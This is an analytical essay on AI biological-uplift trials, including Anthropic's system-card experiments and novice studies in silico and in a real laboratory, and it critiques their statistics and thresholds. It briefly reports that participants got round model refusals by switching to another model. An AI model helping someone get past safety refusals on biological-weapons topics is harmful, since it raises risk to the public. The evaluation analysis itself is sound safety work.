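| Control score | Opus 4 score | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 63% | 51 points | 5.3 |
| 25% | 63% | 38 points | 2.5 |
| 38% | 63% | 25 points | 1.7 |

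The same performance by people with Opus 4 would have been comfortably acceptable if the control group had scored 38%, but a significant additional risk if it had scored 12%. The scores of eight to ten people who did not use the model could therefore have put the result on either side of both thresholds.

The control group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score in the model group would have given a ratio of only 4, below the upper threshold of 5×. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two averages, it was also impossible to meet, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. Anthropic describes human uplift trials as typical of the tests it uses to establish that a model has a dangerous capability. With this control score, the trial could fail to give reassurance, but it could not establish a dangerous capability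 by Anthropic's own ratio.

### Below the threshold, with stricter safeguards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, sets out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required protections. In May 2025, a model needed ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4's 2.53 was close enough to 2.8 that it could not rule out this capability, and it released the model under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action". Sonnet 4, at 1.70, stayed at ASL-2.

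The trial was one of several pieces of evidence, and they did not all agree. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, though it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. On two long virology tasks that the model did alone, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72, where more than 0.80 counted as evidence of a dangerous capability and less than 0.50 as reassuring. But it beat human experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. The threshold for concern was 27, and Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts on 18.

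The decision seems right to me on the arithmetic alone. Both plausible intervals for the ratio include 2.8, so the trial could not show that the true ratio was below 2.8.

 It does mean that 2.8 was not the working cut-off. In practice the line fell somewhere between Sonnet 4's 1.70 and Opus 4's 2.53.

### Eighteen ways to fail

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a narrower, more technical exercise for Claude Mythos Preview. It asked PhD-level biologists with no background in biological weapons or defence to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus. The method is already in the scientific literature. Participants had 16 hours of working time, and graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic said it would consider the result notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical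 failures.

| Arm | Size | Average critical failures (of 18) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 6 people | Not stated in the text |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The Opus 4.5 trial had its own control group of 11. Anthropic writes that people with Mythos Preview produced significantly better protocols than the internet-only group, but it gives the control group's results only in a chart. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card, gives the control group's average as 0.27 of the available points. If that is correct, the biologists with only the internet got about a quarter of the points for a method that is already public.

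With 6 people in one arm and 12 in the other, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large by the usual conventions. A significant result therefore suggests that Mythos Preview helped a good deal, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much, because small trials that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect.

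The comparison between models is even less reliable. People with Opus 4.5 had fewer critical failures than people with its successor, Opus 4.6. But the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three, and Anthropic acknowledges that such differences in conditions may have affected the results. Chance could also explain a gap of one failure between two groups of ten.

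Anthropic ran the model alone, with extra tools, to see whether the participants were failing to get the most out of it, a problem known as elicitation. The five solo runs did about as well as the middle and upper part of the human group, so a typical biologist with the model did no better than the model alone. An attacker might do better by letting the model write the protocol, which a trial of people using a chatbot would not measure.

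Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best one had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four. A protocol that goes from six critical failures to four still doesn't work. Having fewer could matter in a real laboratory, though, where someone might notice and fix two but give up when faced with seven.

### From measured uplift to rated uplift

Anthropic also gave ten PhD-level biologists Mythos Preview and up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic describes no control group for this trial. Outside experts judged how much the model had contributed to each plan and whether the plan could work. Anthropic would have considered even one plan that did well on both notable, but none did. The graders thought the results were similar to those for earlier models.

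Here "uplift" is a grader's opinion. In Anthropic's related exercises, experts rate uplift from 0, for nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. The experts still compare the model's help with what the internet offers, but only by their own judgment. Early red-teaming had the same weakness, which internet-only arms were supposed to remedy.

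A trial doesn't always need a control group. If nobody produces a workable plan with the model, the model hasn't enabled these participants to produce one, whatever they could have done by searching the internet. Once some participants succeed, the lack of a control group becomes a serious problem, because nobody can tell how much of their success to attribute to the model.

Anthropic's policy may explain the change. It now distinguishes CB-1, the ability to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, from CB-2, which concerns new weapons. Anthropic wasn't sure whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1, but it applied the CB-1 safeguards anyway. Anthropic says that once those safeguards are in place, whether a model has crossed the threshold matters less to the overall assessment. Another trial comparing beginners using AI with beginners using only the internet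 probably wouldn't change the decision to apply them.

Anthropic has also changed its definition of CB-2. For Mythos Preview, it was the ability to "significantly help" capable attackers create weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes. Anthropic conceded that, read literally, this already covered many models, and said it would probably revise the wording. By the time it tested Mythos 5, a model had to be able to substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is the main obstacle to making such weapons. The new definition is clearer but harder to meet, and a search engine is no longer the obvious comparison.

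### Specialists and generalists

For Mythos 5, Anthropic formed five teams of three, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of LLMs. The teams were similar in make-up to RAND's cells, but Anthropic describes no team with only the internet. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, and every plan had critical gaps. The one internet-only arm was in a chemistry trial, where seven chemists had the model and three did not. Anthropic reports significant uplift in that trial, but with only three people in the control group, one unusually weak chemist could greatly affect the result.

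Anthropic got its strongest evidence about CB-2 from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an LLM expert, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Every team had access to Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had eliminated the specialists' advantage.

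Six teams are too few to support that conclusion. Generalists would take the top two places in a single ranking one time in five if specialists had no advantage, and about one time in eleven if specialists had an advantage of half a standard deviation. The result therefore favours no advantage over a moderate one by only about two to one. Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. The specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart.

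The design also has no team without the model, so it can't show that the model closed the gap between generalists and specialists. Generalists might have done nearly as well as specialists on this task with only a search engine. To find out, Anthropic would need to test both groups with and without the model and check whether the gap was smaller with it.

Anthropic relies on estimates in place of that comparison. Graders thought the plans that teams wrote with Mythos 5 would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Seven of nine participants in the Mythos 5.1 exercise said they could not have completed it without the model. These opinions are informed, and a difference that large is unlikely to be entirely imaginary. But the graders estimated the time needed to reproduce a particular submission, and a more elaborate submission takes longer to reproduce even if it is no better.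 Anthropic's reviewers repeatedly complained that its models over-engineer their designs.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". As with Opus 4, it added safeguards without deciding that the model had crossed the threshold. It gave the general-release version, Claude Fable 5, new filters that restricted advanced biological research, and reserved the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted users.

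### Comparing each model with the last

More recent decisions rely on comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, placed the model no higher overall than Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reported that the model differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across the chemical and biological tests and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic treats both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1.

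This is a sensible way to save effort when a company releases models every few weeks, but it doesn't measure how far the whole series has moved from the internet-only baseline. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic said its reference point was what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. Small differences between successive models could add up to a large difference from that reference point.

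Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. The passages from its system card that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describe two more 16-hour exercises and mention no internet-only group. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. However, no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

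Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". The complaint is fair, because anyone could compare a result with the 2.8× and 5× thresholds, despite their obvious faults. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, likewise finds that the decision rests mostly on models' failure to show good judgement, original ideas and well-calibrated advice in tests. Those failures are real but hard to express as a number that a later model could exceed.

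### What outsiders can check

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has criticised developers' biological evaluations because outsiders cannot see what they measure. Anthropic says it withholds some thresholds and results because they are sensitive, but shares its complete assessment with the outside partners who test its models before release. The outside testers for Mythos 5.2 included the UK AI Security Institute, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

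Anthropic has good reason to keep the rubrics secret, since a list of the steps that graders consider essential would be useful to an attacker. Withholding the meaning of a ±, the exact size of each group, the method of assignment or the control group's average number of critical failures is much harder to justify, because these details wouldn't help anyone make a weapon and readers can't properly judge the results without them. The Mythos Preview card was an improvement, because in it Anthropic gave the size of every arm, the time allowed and the number of possible critical failures.

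The missing detail also makes it hard to reconcile Anthropic's results with those of other written trials. Neither Meta's trial of Llama 3 nor the much larger one by Gupta and colleagues found a clear gain in biological plans. A stricter definition of a gain doesn't explain the second result, since Opus 4's gain of 38 percentage points was nearly four times the minimum that Gupta and colleagues required. The trials used different models, participants, tasks and scoring schemes, and any of these could explain the different results.

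## Novices answering biology tests on a computer

Judging whether a written plan would work takes an expert, and two experts with different rubrics may disagree. Questions with known answers are easier to score, and a small group of people can answer hundreds of them. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used such questions in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* and found a large effect. They work at the AI company Scale AI, two universities and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that developed some of the tests. "In silico" work is done entirely on a computer, such as diagnosing a failed experiment from a description or designing a DNA sequence.

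### Two groups of novices

Ten participants had mostly studied the humanities or social sciences, including English, film and psychology. Over two months they answered questions from six tests. They alternated between working with and without models, so each person served as their own control.

The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. Researchers randomly assigned each of them to one arm, usually for a single long task, which was either one of three coding tasks or a multi-part virology design problem. Some people in both groups had tested or prompted language models before, so not all of these biology novices were new to AI.

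Participants in the model arm could use several models side by side. They sent a third of their messages to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other models included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers added Claude Opus 4 after it came out halfway through the study, but only 11% of participants used it. People had up to 90 minutes for most questions, five hours for a coding task and 13 hours for the virology problem. Every half hour they recorded their best answer so far and their confidence in it.

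The model arm did better on seven of the eight task sets. These are the average scores that Zhang and colleagues give in their text:

| Test | Internet only | Internet and models | Experts | Models alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular biology | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
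| LAB-Bench (research skills) | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |
| DNA fragment design (coding) | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

On the first three tests, each question lists several statements, usually four to ten, and people get credit only if they select every true one and no false one. Someone guessing at random would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten. The internet-only novices scored 5.1% on virology, which is not far above guessing. One of them wrote, after a question about human pathogens, that the available resources were "far too complex for me to understand". This strict marking doesn't explain the gap between the arms, because the model arm was also ahead at every checkpoint on a measure that gives credit for nearly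 correct answers.

### An odds ratio of 4.16

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, not a risk ratio. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% success rate means odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, which is a success rate of 18%. That agrees with the paper's adjusted accuracies of about 5% without models and just over 17% with them.

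People with models were therefore right about three and a half times as often. If we keep the 5% baseline, the interval corresponds to a success rate between 12% and 27% with models. The difference between 3.5 and 4.16 isn't huge, but it would be much bigger on an easier test. Other writers have repeated the larger number as if it were a ratio of accuracies. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, list it as a "4.16× accuracy uplift" in their table of earlier trials.

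The overall 17% is lower than every score in the model arm's column, probably because it is an estimate for a typical person facing a typical question, and most of the questions were very hard. Raw averages also include the easy questions, which pull them up.

### Experts with less time

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts could use the internet but not LLMs.

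But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The model arm's scores on the human-pathogen test rose over time, so the extra time may explain part of its lead. A fairer comparison would use the answers novices recorded at 30 minutes. However, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the expert scores on the human-pathogen and molecular biology tests come from questions matched to each expert's speciality, which should have helped the experts.

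The coding tasks allow a better comparison. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes these tasks and gives scores for biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience, who had the same five-hour limit as the novices. Twelve of these biologists averaged 33% on DNA fragment design, compared with 77.8% for novices with models. About 15 novices did the task, and their averages would fit 7 of 9 succeeding with models and 1 of 6 without. If so, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that models helped, but the size of the benefit remains very uncertain.

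### Doing worse than the model

On the molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, while a model working alone scored 49.2%. If the novices had pasted in each question and copied that model's answers, they would have scored nearly twice as high.

Most of them asked for direct answers at some point, but their notes show that most also tried to check what the models told them, and about half recorded doubts about which model to believe. Checking is sensible, but a novice who can't judge the evidence may reject a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people failed to get the best out of the models, and report that those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This doesn't prove that deferring caused the higher scores, since people may defer more readily on questions that are easy for the models.

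The comparison is also a little unfair to the novices, because the researchers could identify the best model after marking the answers, while a novice had to choose one without knowing which was right. On the human-pathogen test, the novices did as well as the average model.

Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception, with novices scoring 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. But the test had only 18 questions, and 27.8% is 5 out of 18. The 95% interval runs from about 10% to 54%, so the novices' lead could easily be luck. Some participants had also found questions from this test online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

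When a model scores higher alone than people do with its help, a trial with human participants understates how well someone could do by trusting the model's answers. Anthropic's solo runs with Mythos Preview raised the same problem. The gap has probably grown since this trial, because its models date from the first half of 2025. In November 2026, Reflection AI tested 13 publicly downloadable models on a newer set of human-pathogen questions. The models scored between 48% and 61%, all above the 41.3% that novices reached with the help of the 2025 models, although the two question sets may differ in difficulty.

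### Answers every half hour

Zhang and colleagues measured scores at successive checkpoints, so they could see whether the model gave people a quick head start or helped them keep improving. A trial that records only a final answer can't distinguish the two. Scores in the internet-only arm barely moved after the first checkpoint, while those in the model arm kept rising on most tests. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, says in its own summary that the advantage often grew as people spent longer on a task.

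This suggests that a short trial could miss much of the effect. OpenAI's participants in 2024 spent 20 to 30 minutes on each task, so they would have reached only the first checkpoint here. The result also suggests that novices with a search engine would not catch up if they had more time, at least over an hour or two.

Results from the later checkpoints are harder to interpret because people stopped when they had made no real progress since the previous one. Those still working after 90 minutes may have had harder questions or more patience than those who had finished. Zhang and colleagues hoped to find the point at which models stop helping, but they couldn't because the model arm was still improving on most tests.

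Confidence also rose, by more than accuracy justified. When people in the model arm said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% in the internet-only arm. Models made people's confidence a somewhat better guide to accuracy, but most answers given with full confidence were still wrong.

### A task with the key paper supplied

The models showed no benefit on the longest task, a virology problem. The internet-only arm averaged 58.2% and the model arm 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model arm's scores fell slightly over time.

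Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given everyone the main published paper on the method, so participants only had to understand the right source, not find it. If they are right, much of the models' contribution elsewhere is finding and selecting information, and a good librarian might provide a lot of the same uplift.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result, and only about 15 people did the task. The instructions also left out a required part of the final step, so the researchers scored that step on seven criteria instead of ten. They could test the explanation by giving the paper to a random half of each arm and seeing whether the models' advantage shrank.

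The models also made no difference on one of the coding tasks, where everyone scored zero. According to Liu and colleagues, that task has no published method, and it was also the one on which newer models did worst. The models' biggest success was DNA fragment design, which uses techniques that are widely available in the literature.

### What participants said about refusals

The paper's summary says that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting information relevant to misuse despite the models' safeguards, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Participants wrote about a paragraph of notes after each task, and an LLM labelled the notes by theme. It found complaints about safeguards in 10.4% of cases. In the other 89.6%, participants didn't mention any difficulty, but they may still have had some.

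The percentages in this analysis also fit a total of 77 cases in the model arm, more than the 57 people in the whole study, so some people were probably counted more than once. Some of the labels look unreliable too, because the analysis found "LLM refusal" in 25% of cases in the model arm and 22% in the internet-only arm, where people had no model.

When Zhang and colleagues ran four models on their own on the long virology problem, two refused most or all of it. Participants could switch to another model, as real users can, which may explain why so few complained. But many of the questions may never have triggered the safeguards. The virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, as Reflection AI points out, and much of it resembles what an ordinary researcher would ask. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use, but to show that,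 they would need to test requests that are more plainly dangerous.

### Ten people and hundreds of answers

Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier trials for having as few as 8 to 10 participants, but their own six tests had only ten respondents, who each gave roughly 40 answers or more.

Forty answers from one person are much less informative than one answer from each of forty people, because one person's answers aren't independent, just as the results of OpenAI's five tasks weren't. Alternating between arms solves much of this problem, since a strong participant raises the scores of both. Gupta and colleagues list a mixed-effects model as the method for this trial. Such a model goes further by estimating a separate adjustment for each person and each question. Zhang and colleagues describe models of this kind in detail for their analysis of the notes, but they don't describe the exact model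 behind the 4.16, so it's hard to check how well the interval reflects the small number of people.

Ten people are too few to show how much the benefit varies from one person to another, whatever statistical model is used. The results are good evidence that these ten people did better with AI models. It is less certain how a different ten would have done, though with a gap this large it would be surprising if they had gained nothing.

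Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants' expectations may have biased the results. The researchers may have added to those expectations by asking, after each internet-only task, what roadblocks an LLM might have helped with. They also can't rule out that people in the internet-only arm secretly used a chatbot. They argue that most of those doing the written tests had little reason to cheat, because they were paid by the hour with no bonus for right answers. But those pay terms also gave them little reason to persist with a frustrating search. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives can dramatically affect performance in such trials.

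The models may also have seen the LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam questions in training, since both tests are public. That can't easily explain the main result, because the virology and human-pathogen questions, where the gaps were among the largest, were not public. Public questions would also help participants who were using a search engine, and the researchers had to ask them not to look up the answers.

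### From a score to a skill

These tests cover practical matters such as why an experiment failed, so they are closer to laboratory work than a biology exam is. But Reflection AI cautions that scores on three of them don't show how much a model improves a person's performance in experiments. Hong and colleagues also suggest that benchmarks may overestimate how useful models are to untrained novices, who also need tacit knowledge in a real laboratory. Some participants doubted that they had learned much. One wrote that they were mostly finding answers and that understanding the causes would take much more study.

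There is direct evidence that success on one of the coding tasks can carry over to the laboratory. The task was to write a program for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA, and novices with models did significantly better at it than those without. Liu and colleagues had an OpenAI model, o4-mini, write such programs for a real robot, with a human assistant relaying any error messages to the model. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. The procedure was routine and used a commercial kit, and the robot did the manual work that normally takes practice.

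*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes this kind of arrangement as a neglected risk. A novice might design an experiment with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out, and their lack of practical skill would then matter much less. It calls for a controlled trial of the whole process, with physical results as the outcome.

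## Novices in a real laboratory

In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but the people without Claude did surprisingly well on every task, which left little room for a model to improve on their results. Anthropic thought this suggested that a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back less than many people had assumed. It acknowledged that a trial of eight people doing fairly basic work couldn't establish this, and later co-sponsored a much larger trial.

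*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) gave a three-day task to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no experience of laboratory biology. Participants had to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a common procedure. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with o1 succeeded, compared with one without it. If o1 made no difference, a lead at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in four. With five people per arm, the o1 arm would have needed a lead of at least four successes for the difference to be statistically significant, even on a one-sided test.

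After a second attempt, four of the five people with o1 had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the internet-only arm, but also says that only one more person in that arm succeeded on the second attempt, which would bring the total to two. Either way, the final scores are hard to interpret because experts offered help to anyone who got stuck.

The pilot was more useful for what the researchers observed. Some people found o1's answers so long that reading them slowed the work. While preparing the study, the team also tried an earlier version of ChatGPT, which kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should use detailed observation instead of formal hypothesis tests, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. That makes sense for a study of ten people, but random assignment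 deals with this kind of variation in a large trial, and Hong and colleagues had 153 participants.

### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site, a research non-profit, employs most of the team behind the larger trial. The trial's funders included Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic contributed. Each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

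Participants were novices at laboratory work, but half came from biological fields. Most were undergraduates. Before random assignment, everyone had four hours of training in how to use LLMs. They then spent the trial's 39 sessions working alone in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants in the model arm could use the leading models of mid-2025.

There were five tasks:

- pipetting, or measuring out small volumes of liquid, as a warm-up
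- cell culture, or keeping human cells alive and growing
- molecular cloning, or joining pieces of DNA
- virus production, using a harmless virus
- measuring a quantity of RNA

Cell culture, cloning and virus production were the "core" tasks, chosen because someone building a virus from its genetic sequence would need all three skills. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, so they had to work out the method and pick the materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as many times as they liked.

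The trial was easier than a real project in other ways. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one continuous process. A few novices produced a harmless virus, but they made it from DNA that the researchers had given them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes this as some novices being "able to synthesise a virus".

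### Four successes against five

The pre-registered primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the model arm did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet-only arm (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62 (p = 0.759, one-sided). This is a null result, and the interval is wide because only nine people completed all three tasks.

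The next table gives the success rates for each task reported in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and the rates Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | – | – |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 53% | 58% |
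| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 42% | 63% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | – | – |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 18.8% | 40.4% |

The model arm did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. But it did worse on the core tasks as a whole. The percentages imply that 14 people with models and 9 without produced the virus. Of these, 4 with models and 5 without had also finished cloning. The model arm's deficit therefore depends on which individuals happened to succeed at both tasks, and one more such person in that arm would have eliminated it.

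The model arm's lead in virus production is also a little misleading. People could attempt that task only after succeeding at cell culture, and more people in the model arm did. Among those who qualified, about 26% of the model arm and 21% of the internet-only arm produced the virus. Models may have helped mainly by getting more people through cell culture.

### Cell culture

The strongest evidence of uplift comes from cell culture, where 53 participants (68.8%) succeeded with models and 42 (55.3%) succeeded without them (p = 0.059). This analysis includes the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, some of whom had little opportunity to succeed. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without (p = 0.025).

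An analysis limited to people who stayed can mislead if a model affects who stays. Struggling participants might, for example, be more likely to persist when they have a chatbot. The restricted analysis shows little sign of that, since it removes 13 people from the model arm and 12 from the internet-only arm. The gap is 11 people in both analyses, and the p-value falls below 5% in the restricted one because the same 11 extra successes come from a smaller group.

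The cell culture result in the full sample is also close to the threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues originally registered a z-test, which is unreliable when successes are very rare, and switched to Fisher's exact test before they knew who was in which arm. The switch was sensible for the primary outcome, but cell culture had plenty of successes, and a standard z-test would have given a p-value of about 0.04. However, both tests are one-sided, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks, arguing that each reflects a distinct skill.

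People in the model arm also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average (p = 0.02) and needed fewer attempts. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that models helped novices with cell culture, though more than half of novices could do it with only the internet.

### Planned and unplanned analyses

Hong and colleagues registered the primary outcome, the success criteria and the one-sided hypothesis before the trial began. They registered a detailed analysis plan after participants had started but before anyone had matched results to arms. They also changed some criteria. On the second day, for instance, they added an easier pipetting standard so that people who failed the full one could move on, and after the trial they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success. They didn't know which arm the samples came from when they lowered that threshold, so they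 couldn't have chosen it to favour either arm. Without that blinding, changing a threshold after the data are in would usually be a serious problem.

The trial's most quoted figure, a 1.42-fold improvement, comes from a post-hoc analysis, one devised after the results were seen. Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so tasks with many successes help inform the estimates for tasks with few. It also accounts for differences in participants' skill.

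The statistical model's estimated risk ratio for completing the core tasks is 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and its starting assumptions are right. For a "typical" task of this kind that was not in the trial, the estimated risk ratio is 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), and the estimated probability that LLMs help is 85.5%.

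The 1.42 is an estimate of success on a whole task, although *From Protocol to Pipette* describes it as an improvement in step-by-step advancement. It doesn't mean that novices with models were 1.42 times as likely to complete the core tasks, since slightly fewer of them did than novices without models. The estimate also depends heavily on pipetting and cell culture, where most of the successes were. If models help with cell culture but not with cloning, an average of the two is of limited use for predicting who could do both.

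Hong and colleagues also divided every task except pipetting into smaller steps, 22 in all, and found that the model arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the steps are far from independent. Someone who never starts a task fails all of its steps, so an early lead tends to carry through to the end. A fairer analysis counts each person once per task, by the furthest step they reached. By that measure, the probability that models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Results on the pre-registered "milestones", intermediate goals that came fairly late in each task, were a little less favourable, with the model arm slightly behind on virus production.

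These exploratory results suggest that models helped people get started and get further. An eight-week trial is too short to show whether that matters, because a person who has reached the last step might succeed with another month of work or might be stuck there for good.

### Where the planning went wrong

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the model arm to complete the core tasks. About 75 people per arm would have given a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. But only about 6% of all participants completed them, and the trial had around a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

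The assumed success rates came from pilot simulations. For cell culture with the internet alone, the assumed rate was 53% and the actual rate was 55%, so it is puzzling that Hong and colleagues describe success at cell culture as much higher than anticipated. They may have been thinking of the common view that cell culture depends on skills people learn from a mentor. For cloning and virus production, the assumed rates were more than three times the actual rates in both arms. The trial's planners had also expected models to help most with cloning, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%, but cloning was the only task on which the model arm did worse than the internet-only arm.

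Other people's predictions were closer, but still too high. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts that 77 people made before the result was known. They were 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was 12% for the internet-only arm and 27% for the model arm. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, while the virologists' medians were 30% and 40%.

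The virologists may have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner, though there were only 17 of them, so the difference from the other groups could be due to chance. Their error matters because much of the concern about LLMs rests on experts' judgement of what a novice could do with a model's answer, and here the experts overestimated what novices could do even without a model.

### YouTube and wrong answers

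Participants in the model arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day and used LLMs more than any single website. But when the researchers asked what had helped most, both arms named YouTube, ahead of any individual model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette, which is hard to convey in text. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models because participants could divide their time among several.

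Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the internet-only arm became more convinced that an LLM would have helped them, while people who had LLMs became less convinced that the models were helping. Both arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration.

Heavier use of the models had no clear link with success. Some people in the model arm hardly used them, while others exchanged more than a million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Hong and colleagues checked whether heavier users did better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for the analysis, and found an odds ratio of 1.39 (interval 0.71 to 2.73). They take this as evidence against the idea that benefit simply increases with use. But the interval is compatible with a substantial benefit. People also chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions,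 which would hide any advantage.

In the chat logs, the models gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture. In cloning, where people needed help analysing DNA sequences and choosing materials, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people in the internet-only arm, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

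### Twelve successes out of 29

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat logs and laboratory notebooks to see where participants had failed at cloning. The analysis was a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, which helped develop the tests in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. Cloning began with planning, in which participants chose pieces of DNA and a way to join them, and then moved to bench work.

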